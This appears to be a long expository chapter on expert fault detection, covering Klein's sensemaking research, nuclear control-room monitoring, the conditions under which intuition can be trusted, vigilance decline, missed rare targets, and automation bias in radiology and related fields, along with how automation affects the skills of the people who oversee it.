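Experts do not always use their expertise. Klein's team call a person's orientation towards a situation their stance, which can range from denying that anything could go wrong, through confidence and alertness, to over-reacting to every minor sign. Fatigue, workload and distraction all affect it. The instructor had seen many babies deteriorate and was looking for the next one, while the trainee was monitoring and recording. Skilled weather forecasters start work by looking for what they call the problem of the day, the unsettled part of the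 weather that will need close watching, whereas less skilled forecasters often just try to make the best estimate they can.

In half of the neonatal cases, the nurses were already vigilant, which helped them see what early signs meant. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often nurses are vigilant when nothing is wrong. A nurse who has spotted a serious illness may also remember having been more alert than she was.

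An alert nurse may stop to read the chart and so get better at telling sick babies from healthy ones (greater sensitivity), or she may only call the doctor sooner about both (a lower criterion). Stories that cover only sick babies can't show which happened. Klein's team also suspected that people who receive a computer's assessment would be slower to spot early trouble than people who build their own picture. If so, stance depends partly on how the work is organised.

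### What the incident accounts can support

The 2005 theory is based on a review of more than 1,000 incident accounts from earlier interview projects. The interviewees included 19 neonatal nurses, 37 weather forecasters and the 26 officers of the first fireground study, so the theory and the RPD model share some evidence. The researchers added only eight new interviews on noticing problems, five with wildland fire commanders and three with surgeons. They did not code the incidents or count how often each kind of noticing occurred, and they presented the results as untested hypotheses.

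The review also concentrated on difficult cases with subtle cues. That was a sensible way to study the gap in Cowan's model, but it biases the comparison against the model, because adding up obvious discrepancies would work worst in these cases. The review gives good reason to think that experts sometimes need a new frame before they can make sense of the evidence. It doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary work, and the false-alarm rate is unknown here too.

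The NRC has since made detecting and noticing a separate function in a framework for analysing how control-room crews fail. Its review describes this function as overlapping with making sense of a situation, in no fixed order, which is close to what Klein's team proposed. But the framework applies this idea without testing it, and according to the review itself, many of its links between causes and failures rest on expert judgement.

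### Watching a nuclear plant

Field studies of nuclear control rooms began with how operators monitor a plant during normal running. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns first studied two Canadian plants, one with an older control room that had almost nothing but hard-wired analogue instruments, and one with a newer room that had slightly more computer technology. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, concluded from the fieldwork that monitoring during normal running is closer to solving problems than to a vigilance task, in which someone waits for a rare signal. Many people had assumed that normal running was placid and that monitoring it resembled a vigilance task.

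Operators need to know what is normal because the readings in a plant change constantly, as *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* describes. Equipment that is already broken adds to this noise and can hide a new fault. Operators who know that a valve leaks already have an explanation for any symptom that a leaking valve could cause. Klein's team warn that when there are multiple faults, people may attribute every symptom to the first one they found and overlook a second, possibly worse one.

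Operators modified the control room that the designers had left them, which Roth calls "finishing the design", and some of these changes moved part of the mental work onto the equipment. The Canadian operators even changed set-points and alarm levels, according to *Safety implications of cultural and cognitive issues in nuclear power plant operation* (Carvalho, dos Santos and Vidal, 2006). If an operator moves an alarm limit close to the current reading, the alarm will sound for a small change that the original limit would let pass. The limit then reflects what the operator expects that day, which the designer could not have known. The danger is that a temporary setting can stay in place after it is no longer needed, as on the Royal Majesty, which was at sea with its depth alarm still on the harbour setting.

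In a later study, *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) tested whether these habits were limited to old control rooms. They watched 11 operators for about 88 hours in a newer, computer-based control room. The operators used many of the same strategies as those in the older rooms, but in most cases carried them out through different behaviour. The strategies are therefore less likely to be just a response to one kind of equipment.

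*More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, an account of the same observations, reports that operators kept their workload within what they could handle, so what they noticed must have depended partly on what they had decided to leave alone. It also reports that the computer-based room required more knowledge of the interface, as distinct from the plant. Operators in a hard-wired room had to add possibilities that the fixed instruments did not offer, whereas those using computer displays had to narrow down the possibilities until the screens showed what mattered at the moment.

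These studies are better evidence of how operators keep watch than of how well they do it. The researchers observed control rooms during normal operation, when serious faults are rare, so they had little chance to see an operator miss one. They also did not compare operators who used more of these aids with operators who used fewer.

### What "normal" consists of in a control room

In such a plant, an operator's stored picture of normal has to cover how readings usually move together at each stage of operation and how much they vary when nothing is wrong, rather than one fixed set of correct readings. The operator also needs to know what is out of order that day, which repairs and tests are under way, and how each of these affects the displays. Any of these may explain an odd reading. An ordinary reading may also be a bad sign if a repair in progress should have changed it.

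Operators' knowledge of what is normal also includes the limits of their instruments. A temperature probe that can't register anything above 150°F can't show that the real temperature has reached 500°F, and operators who know this will not treat its reading as proof that all is well. Instruments in the plants sometimes gave wrong readings, and operators sometimes left the control room to look at a component directly. They valued direct observation because it did not depend on a sensor.

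Some of this knowledge reaches operators only through conversation. Carvalho and colleagues recorded five crews at one plant for 40 hours, 16 of them in a simulator. In one episode, a crew shutting down the reactor would need steam from an auxiliary boiler. The previous shift had worked on boiler 1, which was listed as available in the paperwork. The foreman said it was "theoretically" available. The operator of the auxiliary panels doubted it, because he had heard from workers in the field that there was a scaffold near the boiler. He chose boiler 2, which the previous shift had not tested, and it failed to start. The supervisor sent him to look. Half an hour later he reported that the scaffold was there to hold up some tubes and was no reason not to start boiler 1.

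The doubt was a false alarm and took up the crew's time, but it wasn't foolish, because written records lag behind ongoing work and a scaffold is a reasonable sign that a job isn't finished. Like the instructor in the neonatal unit, the operator used background knowledge to see meaning in something that others might have overlooked. Interviewers who ask experts for memorable incidents will probably hear about cases like the baby's and not about false alarms like the one with the boiler.

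Operators may also be unable to describe parts of what they know. In the year after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a research team watched control-room operators handle simulated faults. Woods and Hollnagel recount that one operator would walk over to the reactor displays, and the observers couldn't tell how he knew to check them. When asked what had prompted such checks, the operators gave only vague answers.

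## When can an expert's sense that something is wrong be trusted?

An operator who can't explain what prompted a check may still have responded to something real. Colleagues deciding whether to act on the hunch can't wait for the outcome, so they need another way to judge it. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein came from opposite sides of this question and worked on it together for several years. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they had expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

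### Opposite starting points

Gary Klein's respect for experts came from studying fire commanders and, later, neonatal nurses, who could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Beth Crandall and a colleague asked them about particular cases and listed the cues they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later interviews with nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings.

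Daniel Kahneman had reason to distrust such feelings. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and came away from each interview convinced he could predict how the candidate would do. The training school's figures showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. In the same period, he read Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies comparing clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only some of the clinicians' information.

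Inconsistency explains part of this. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and he worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales. A formula that applied a clinician's own weights in the same way to every new case was almost always more accurate than the clinician.

Researchers in Klein's field compare experts with their peers, while those in Kahneman's compare them with the best possible use of the available information. A nurse could therefore be the best on her ward and still do worse than a formula that uses the same information.

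### Regular cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to something stored in memory. It follows that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning stable relationships between things an observer could in principle identify and what happens next. The expert must also have had the chance to learn these relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

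The first condition can hold even when outcomes are very uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands but win over time because the game has regularities they can learn. There is very probably some early sign that a building is about to collapse in a fire. A public sign that a share is about to fall is unlikely, because traders would already have acted on it and moved the price.

People can also get plenty of practice and feedback and still learn the wrong thing. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called such environments wicked. His main example is an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. His predictions would have looked very accurate. Someone could have exposed the problem only by comparing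 these patients with others he suspected but did not touch.

It can be hard to know whether an environment meets the first condition, that it has valid cues. Philip Tetlock spent some 15 years collecting experts' long-term political forecasts, which were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political events can't be forecast, but they admit that this wasn't obvious when Tetlock began. If good performance by experts is the only evidence that an environment has valid cues, nobody can use the condition to decide in advance whom to trust. It is more useful where there is an independent reason to expect cues, such as the physics of a burning building.

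Opportunity to learn doesn't guarantee skill either. Baseball scouts had many chances to learn which players would do well, but still gave too much weight to how a player looked.

### A nurse's worry and an officer's calm

A neonatal nurse watching for sepsis nearly meets both conditions. Infection can change a baby's skin, temperature and behaviour before the diagnosis is certain, and an experienced nurse has seen many sick and healthy babies. If she overlooks an infection, the baby will usually become plainly ill, so she finds out about her misses. Her feedback on false alarms is probably worse. If a doctor starts antibiotics on her word and the baby does well, she may think she was right even if the baby was never infected, unless she follows up the laboratory results.

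An officer judging whether a ship's position system is working also has valid cues. On the Royal Majesty these included the letters on the GPS screen, the second receiver, and lights that should not have been there. But officers learn little about such cues on ordinary voyages, because a reliable receiver seldom fails. The ship arrives safely whether or not the officer checked carefully, so the feedback is the same either way. The officer's feeling that all is well is right nearly every time, but mainly because nearly every voyage is normal. A colleague should therefore give more weight to the nurse's worry than to the officer's feeling that all is well.

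A skilled person's worry is also less reliable when faults are rare. The reviewer who caught 80% of abnormal AI outputs was right in only about 14% of flags, because only 1% of the outputs were abnormal. If an operator's hunches are right equally often, a single hunch may not justify shutting down a plant, but it justifies a check if missing a fault would be more than about six times as bad as checking unnecessarily.

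Where cues are weak, a formula may be more accurate than an expert. A review of 136 studies by Grove and colleagues in 2000 found that formulas were more accurate than clinical judgement in 63, roughly as accurate in 65 and less accurate in 8. Kahneman and Klein attribute this mainly to formulas using weak cues consistently. They also expect algorithms to outperform people in highly predictable environments, where occasional lapses of attention cause most human errors. Monitoring a very reliable machine is close to this second case. However, building a formula requires data from similar past cases, which nobody has for a new kind of fault.

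### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein both consider the strength of an intuition unreliable evidence that it is right, because people can't tell where their intuitions come from. An operator's intuition based on hundreds of cases may feel the same as one based on a superficial resemblance. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave the wrong answer, although they could have found the mistake by adding up the two prices.

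Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, rather than on how good it is. Several sources that repeat the same weak evidence can therefore make a person very sure. The Royal Majesty's officers, for example, had several sources that all relied on the same GPS receiver. The number of independent sources an operator has is more informative than how sure the operator is.

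Confidence still has some value. The research that Kahneman and Klein cite finds that its correlation with accuracy is not consistently high, so some people may judge their own accuracy well. Klein's impression, based on fieldwork rather than measurement, is that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually resist giving opinions outside their field. On that basis, he and Kahneman suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error help people learn where their competence ends.

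### Skill that covers only part of a job

In 1992 James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop expertise. Livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at sensing fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and they believe most professions have it.

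If an operator is usually right about common faults, the control room crew will probably believe them about a rare one. The operator and the crew may not realise that the operator's skill doesn't extend to the rare fault.

Experts can often recognise that a case fits no familiar category, which Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of real expertise. They distinguish this from knowing whether one's own intuition is sound. Experts get practice at detecting broken patterns in the outside world, which is what spotting an anomaly requires. Judging an intuition would require them to detect patterns in their own thinking, and even experts seem to be poor at that. If this distinction is right, an expert's "I've never seen it do this" deserves more trust than "I'm sure it's the pump".

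### How experience can blind

In 1993 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described how operators handled real and simulated emergencies in places such as nuclear plants and steel mills. Operators who got into difficulty had usually read the situation correctly at first, or at least plausibly given the little evidence they had. They went wrong by keeping that first reading as the evidence changed and by finding reasons to dismiss whatever didn't fit. De Keyser and Woods called this fixation. In terms of the data/frame model, these operators preserved a frame they should have questioned.

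Knowledge can make it easier to dismiss awkward evidence. Paul Feltovich and colleagues (2001) studied paediatric cardiologists working on a garden-path case, which at first points towards the wrong diagnosis. They catalogued the arguments people used to explain away contrary findings, and called them knowledge shields. When a test gives an odd result, an expert can think of several reasons why the test might be wrong, while a beginner may not think of any. Experts may therefore be more prone to fixation than beginners, but this is a plausible conjecture and has not been measured.

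Woods and colleagues reported in 1987 that people who joined an incident late often detected and correctly diagnosed problems the crew had missed. The newcomers were not committed to the crew's first interpretation. They also arrived when more evidence was available, so the comparison is not quite fair to the crew, who had to interpret the evidence piece by piece.

A newcomer can also accept the crew's mistake. The second officer of the Royal Majesty had just arrived on the bridge, but accepted the ship's wrong position when taking over the watch. A newcomer probably helps most by looking at the readings before hearing what the crew thinks.

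People who learn patterns quickly may have a weakness in routine work. Brouwers (2022), in a doctoral thesis at Macquarie University in Sydney, found that a strong capacity to use cues and spot patterns in moving displays could lead people astray in highly regular environments. The people who rely most on a pattern have the most to unlearn when it breaks, even if it has been a good guide all morning.

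Experts sometimes explain away an anomaly, but they can also fail to notice it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not see it, though with so small a group the true rate could be anywhere between about 63% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked directly at its location.

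None of the untrained people who tried the same search saw the gorilla either, so the result doesn't show that expertise caused the radiologists to miss it. It does show that skill at one search gives limited protection against missing something else. When a radiologist looking for nodules reports nothing unusual, that is reasonable evidence about nodules but much weaker evidence about the rest of the scan. The same applies when an operator who has been watching one part of a plant says everything looks normal.

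### Measuring recognition instead of years

If experience can produce both skill and misplaced confidence, years of service are a poor way to choose whom to trust. In *An objective approach to identifying diagnostic expertise among power system controllers*, Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues (2013) tried to measure the use of cues directly. They gave four short tasks to 65 electrical power network controllers as part of in-service training. The scores fell into three clusters, which the researchers identified with novices, competent operators and experts. Controllers in different clusters also differed in how well they diagnosed problems.

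Loveday, Wiggins and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying Diagnostic Experts*, used the same kinds of task with 50 staff in paediatric intensive care:

- In the first task, a bedside monitor shows one abnormal reading, and the person has to find it. In one version the screen appears for only 1.5 seconds.
- In the second, two phrases flash up and the person rates how closely they are related.
- In the third, the person chooses a response to a described case and then rates how useful nine types of information were.
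- The fourth gives a vague case and a list of information screens, and the software records whether the person opens them in the order listed or picks them out of order.

The researchers' analysis divided the staff into 26 "genuine experts" and 24 "experienced non-experts". The experts were more accurate, found the abnormal reading in about 30% less time, and were less likely to open the screens in the listed order. Years of experience, which ranged from 3 to 26, correlated at most 0.33 with any score, so they accounted for no more than about 11% of the variation.

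The weak link with years of experience is a useful finding, but the label "genuine expert" is too strong. K-means clustering, the method of analysis, sorts people into however many groups the researcher specifies, and the higher-scoring group will look better on the tasks used to form it. The intensive-care study did not separately test whether its experts diagnosed patients more accurately. People can also score higher on the second and third tasks by spreading their ratings widely, whether or not the ratings are right.

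The power-control study is stronger because Loveday and colleagues related the clusters to diagnostic performance. But diagnosis usually begins after someone knows there is a problem, and in the bedside-monitor task people know there is an abnormal reading to find. These results therefore do not show how well the scores predict whether an operator will notice a fault unprompted or how often the operator will raise a false alarm.

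Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, studied conditions closer to everyday monitoring. They gave a later version of the test to 38 controllers from four Australian power-distribution control rooms. The controllers then wore eye-tracking glasses and a forehead sensor during two 20-minute periods of normal work. The sensor measured blood oxygen in the front of the brain, which tends to rise with mental effort.

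Controllers with higher test scores showed smaller rises from their resting level, after the researchers allowed for how busy each period had felt. Sturman and colleagues interpret this as lower mental load, which might leave more attention for something unexpected. They also predicted that these controllers would move their eyes differently, but found no significant difference. A smaller rise could mean that these controllers found the work easier or that they put less effort into it. The researchers would need to count the faults these controllers caught and missed to tell which explanation mattered for detection.

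### Questions to ask about a hunch

When an operator says that a reading looks wrong, colleagues will rarely have a test score to consult. They can still ask whether this kind of trouble gives reliable signs, whether this case resembles the ones the operator learned from, and whether the operator has learned how similar hunches turned out, including those that were wrong. They can also ask what the operator would expect to see, and by when, if the current hunch were wrong.

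Judged by these questions, the nurse had good grounds for distrusting the blood-sugar strip. Low blood sugar gives visible signs, laboratory tests can show a nurse whether she has read those signs correctly, and she asked for a measurement that could have proved her wrong. The Israeli general who had the Libyan airliner forced down had much weaker grounds for his conclusion. He must have had little practice at judging lost airliners, and he relied on the fact that he could not think of an innocent reason for the turn west.

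These two cases are easy to sort because their outcomes are known. Kahneman and Klein drew their conditions from existing research and did not test them as a checklist for use during an incident. Meeting the conditions is therefore a reason to take a hunch seriously, but it does not prove the hunch is right.

In an emergency, the most practical question is what observation would prove the hunch wrong, because a crew can ask it without knowing the operator's record. If the check is easy, they can make it even when the answers to the other questions are poor. An operator who can't name one may still be right, but will find it easy to explain away whatever happens next. The question is equally useful for testing a belief that nothing is wrong. If the Royal Majesty's map was right, the Loran-C receiver should have shown the same position, but at the site of the grounding it did not.

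## How does automation change an operator's ability to notice faults?

Operators learn to recognise faults through practice with feedback, but they get little of either when their equipment nearly always works. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that this makes the operator's job harder, and that better automation can make the problem worse. Her examples came mainly from chemical plants and similar industries, with some from aircraft.

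### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable. They leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks depend on skills that operators used to maintain by running the process themselves.

An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. According to Bainbridge, a former expert who has spent years only monitoring may control the process like a beginner. This also makes faults harder to notice, because if the readings swing after the operator takes over, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a correction.

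Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm in an automated plant starts without that picture. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom later generations could not replace.

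Automation can also hide the symptoms of a fault. Suppose a tank develops a leak and a controller keeps its level steady by opening the inlet valve a little further each hour. The level looks normal until the valve is fully open, then drops quickly. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor their own controls for unusual movements and to fail obviously. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver did nearly the opposite when it switched to dead reckoning and went on supplying positions. Bainbridge also doubted that keeping a log would hold operators' attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The ship's officers, for example, copied coordinates every hour from a screen that was showing the warning letters.

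Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. The computer may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on earlier research, some of which supports the opposite view. One study that Bainbridge cites found that manual control gave better results than automation when there was only one thing to control, but that an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots dealing with an emergency in the aircraft itself reported planning more when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think. Automation can therefore free an operator's attention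 for noticing faults. Whether the operator uses it that way depends on several separate effects, which researchers have measured with very different methods.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more submarines as their patrols went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes how Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved the same distance round a blank face every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip.

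*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after 30 minutes recovered fully. A telephone message urging people to try harder also sharply improved performance, but warning them to expect more signals at a particular time made no difference.

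*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reports results from three early laboratories in which people missed 15% to 33% of the signals at the start of a watch and between a quarter and half at the end. That would be a poor record for a safety system, but people were still catching at least half the signals. Bainbridge's conclusion from such studies, that nobody can watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little is happening, therefore overstates the result.

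It is also unclear how much of the decline would occur in a control room, where operators have more to look at than a pointer. Experiments with more complicated displays have had mixed results. In one, the performance of people who watched three displays at once declined faster than usual. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. The nuclear operators whom Mumaw and colleagues observed spent much of their shift investigating changing readings, so findings from a study of boredom may not apply well to them. The findings probably apply better to a ship's officer watching a steady map display at night.

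Well-learned recognition may be less prone to decline during a watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until they could do it with little effort. Their performance then stayed stable through the watch, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate effort declined. This is encouraging for experts looking for familiar faults, but hardly anybody gets several hundred chances to practise spotting a rare one.

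Researchers still disagree about what declines. By 1963 one pair of experimenters had found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, and another that they became worse at telling signals from other events, an ability called sensitivity. A later view was that reluctance explains most of the decline when events come slowly, and that sensitivity also falls when they come fast. The 2025 review questions the evidence for the fall in sensitivity, partly because people in these studies raise so few false alarms, which makes d', the measure of sensitivity, hard to estimate.

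People may also stop looking for a while. Suppose the reviewer from earlier, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, stops paying attention for a quarter of the cases and flags none of those. Their hit rate falls to 60% and their false-alarm rate to 3.75%, so the calculated d' falls from 2.49 to 2.03 and c rises from 0.40 to 0.76. The reviewer appears both less sensitive and more cautious, although nothing changed while they were paying attention. A rest or a second watcher would help this person more than training in what faults look like.

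### Faults that almost never happen

Rarity adds to the difficulty caused by time on watch. As a system improves, faults become a smaller share of the cases an operator sees, and people miss a larger share of rare targets than of common ones. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a cluttered background and varied how often a tool was present. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports the miss rates in the table, and the last two columns apply them to 1,000 images.

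| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed | Targets in 1,000 images | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 500 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 10 | 3 |

The last column shows that if an improvement cuts faults from 10% of cases to 1%, the number missed falls from 16 to 3, even though the operator becomes nearly twice as likely to miss each one. Greater reliability is therefore worth having even though it makes the operator a weaker safeguard. But it is dangerous to assume that the operator will still catch 84% of faults and to remove other safeguards on that basis.

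This effect differs from the decline in detection over a watch. Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so a person who looked away missed them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in these searches the image stays in view until the person chooses to move on.

Answering too quickly may explain many misses of rare targets. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last response and found that they could catch many of their own misses. People had become used to answering "nothing there" and sometimes pressed the key before they could stop themselves. An undo button would solve most of the problem if this were the whole explanation, but it fits badly with radiology, where a report takes longer than a key press.

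In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening caseload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were positive. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study, the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The cancers were identical, so case difficulty can't explain the gap. However, the radiologists knew the later session was a test, which may have made them more careful.

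When targets are rare, people usually detect a smaller share of them and also raise fewer false alarms, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This suggests that they demand more evidence before flagging something and stop searching sooner. That is sensible when most doubtful cases are normal, unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm, as with a cancer or a ship heading for a shoal.

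Some kinds of fault are much rarer than faults in general. In mammography, about 0.5% of images show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a phone game about airport baggage screening, and reports that players detected such rare items extremely poorly. Mistakes matter less to players than to radiologists, but no laboratory could run enough trials to study targets this rare. An operator who is good at detecting faults overall could still be poor at detecting one that occurs only every few years.

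### Accepting a machine's advice or its silence

Many operators have an automated aid that reports what it detects, and how they use it can affect what they notice. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on two related habits. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. Complacency is watching an automated system less closely than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed. It appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They found evidence of both habits in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not remove complacency.

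Complacency is hard to prove from a missed failure. An operator with ten instruments to watch should look least often at the most reliable one, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show that the operator was complacent, a researcher needs to work out how often the operator should have looked at it.

Automation bias is easier to test, because an experimenter can deliberately give wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image is. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

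When the suggestion was right, all groups chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced radiologists, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced. The very experienced group had only five members, and a wrong grade isn't always a missed cancer, since it may only change how soon the patient comes back. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. A better system would make fewer errors, but the research on rare targets gives no reason to think that radiologists would catch a larger share of them.

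In a newer study, Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology specialists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The specialists' estimates improved overall with the advice, but they also showed a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning cases in which someone abandoned a correct first estimate because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent. The 7% cannot be compared with Dratsch's figures, which count every wrong answer given alongside a wrong suggestion, including those a radiologist might have given anyway. Asking for an answer before showing the advice lets researchers see which errors the advice caused, but it may also make people more willing to stand by their own judgement.

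*The message matters*, a 2024 study of searches for rare cancers, reports that changes to a computer aid's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected the cancers. The strength of automation bias therefore depends partly on how the aid presents its advice, and a figure from one system may not hold for another.

### Losing a skill through disuse

Bainbridge worried mainly about what happens to people after they have used automation for some time, and testing this requires comparing the same people before and after. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish colonoscopy centres that had started using AI to highlight possible growths on the video of the bowel. They compared only examinations done without the AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

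The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate was 28.4% in the 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% in the 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is about 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

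Other explanations are more plausible. The study did not randomly assign patients to aided or unaided examinations, so the unaided patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between the patients, which helps but can't rule this out. The adenoma detection rate is also not a hit rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The centres were busier in the later period too, doing 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 before. Critics of the study have suggested that tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas.

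Even if the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder might reverse that change in attention or habit, whereas lost perceptual skill would need fresh practice. A trial that randomly switched the AI off for some examinations, and had a second doctor check for missed growths, could help distinguish these explanations.

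The strongest statements about loss of skill go further than the evidence. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They gather reports of weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and users who approve an agent's requests without paying much attention. But this is a position paper, and it groups together effects that need different remedies, since someone who approves requests too readily may not have lost any skill.

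### Receiving an assessment or building one

In 2005, Klein's team predicted that people given a computer's assessment would be slower to spot early trouble, which makes sense under the data/frame model. Someone given a frame has done less of the searching that would show where it doesn't fit. They may also not know which data the computer used, or what data should come next if its assessment is right.

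Klein's team cites two relevant studies. Layton and colleagues (1994) found that people re-planning flights missed flaws in solutions that a computer proposed for them to review. Guerlain and colleagues (1999) studied laboratory staff who identify antibodies in blood samples. The staff worked through each case themselves while a computer gave reminders and criticised their reasoning. With this help, they did better on difficult cases, including ones that were hard for people or the machine alone.

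The results fit the prediction. Bainbridge had already written that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than those who generate the actions themselves. But neither study tests the prediction directly, because both gave people a problem to solve, and the prediction is about how soon someone notices a problem. The studies also used different tasks and different people, so comparing them can't show that criticism works better than recommendation in general.

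A 2001 study by Olson and Sarter suggests one reason why reviewing automation's proposals is hard. Airline pilots in simulated flights had to accept or reject changes that the automation proposed. Some of these changes conflicted with safe operation, and the pilots often failed to see this because they could not anticipate how a change would affect the aircraft's later configuration.

Having operators do their own thinking has drawbacks. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which operators did worse with a computer aid because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. A machine that criticises people's reasoning also works only when they are reasoning about something. Laboratory staff do this as they rule out one antibody after another, but an operator watching a steady plant may do no such reasoning for hours. Criticism seems better suited to helping people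 diagnose a problem than notice one.

### Displays that show how the plant works

A designer can also help operators work out the plant's state for themselves. A conventional control-room display is a diagram of pipes, pumps and valves with a reading beside each. An ecological display is based on an analysis of what the plant has to do, and shows how the readings relate to one another, for instance by comparing the heat entering a piece of equipment with the heat leaving it. In steady running the two must balance, so a mismatch means something is wrong, even if nobody foresaw the fault and gave it an alarm.

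Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested this with six licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of their own reactor type. The new displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern the six operators responsible for that side. After about seven hours of training, each operator used three kinds of display: a computer version of the old wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and the ecological one.

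Each crew went through six scenarios, three with faults covered by plant procedures and three with unfamiliar faults that no procedure could resolve. In the first 5 to 10 minutes of each scenario, before any alarm sounded, operators could find trouble only by monitoring. They then spent 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. Experts had listed in advance what a good operator would do at each stage, and an expert observer awarded points for doing it.

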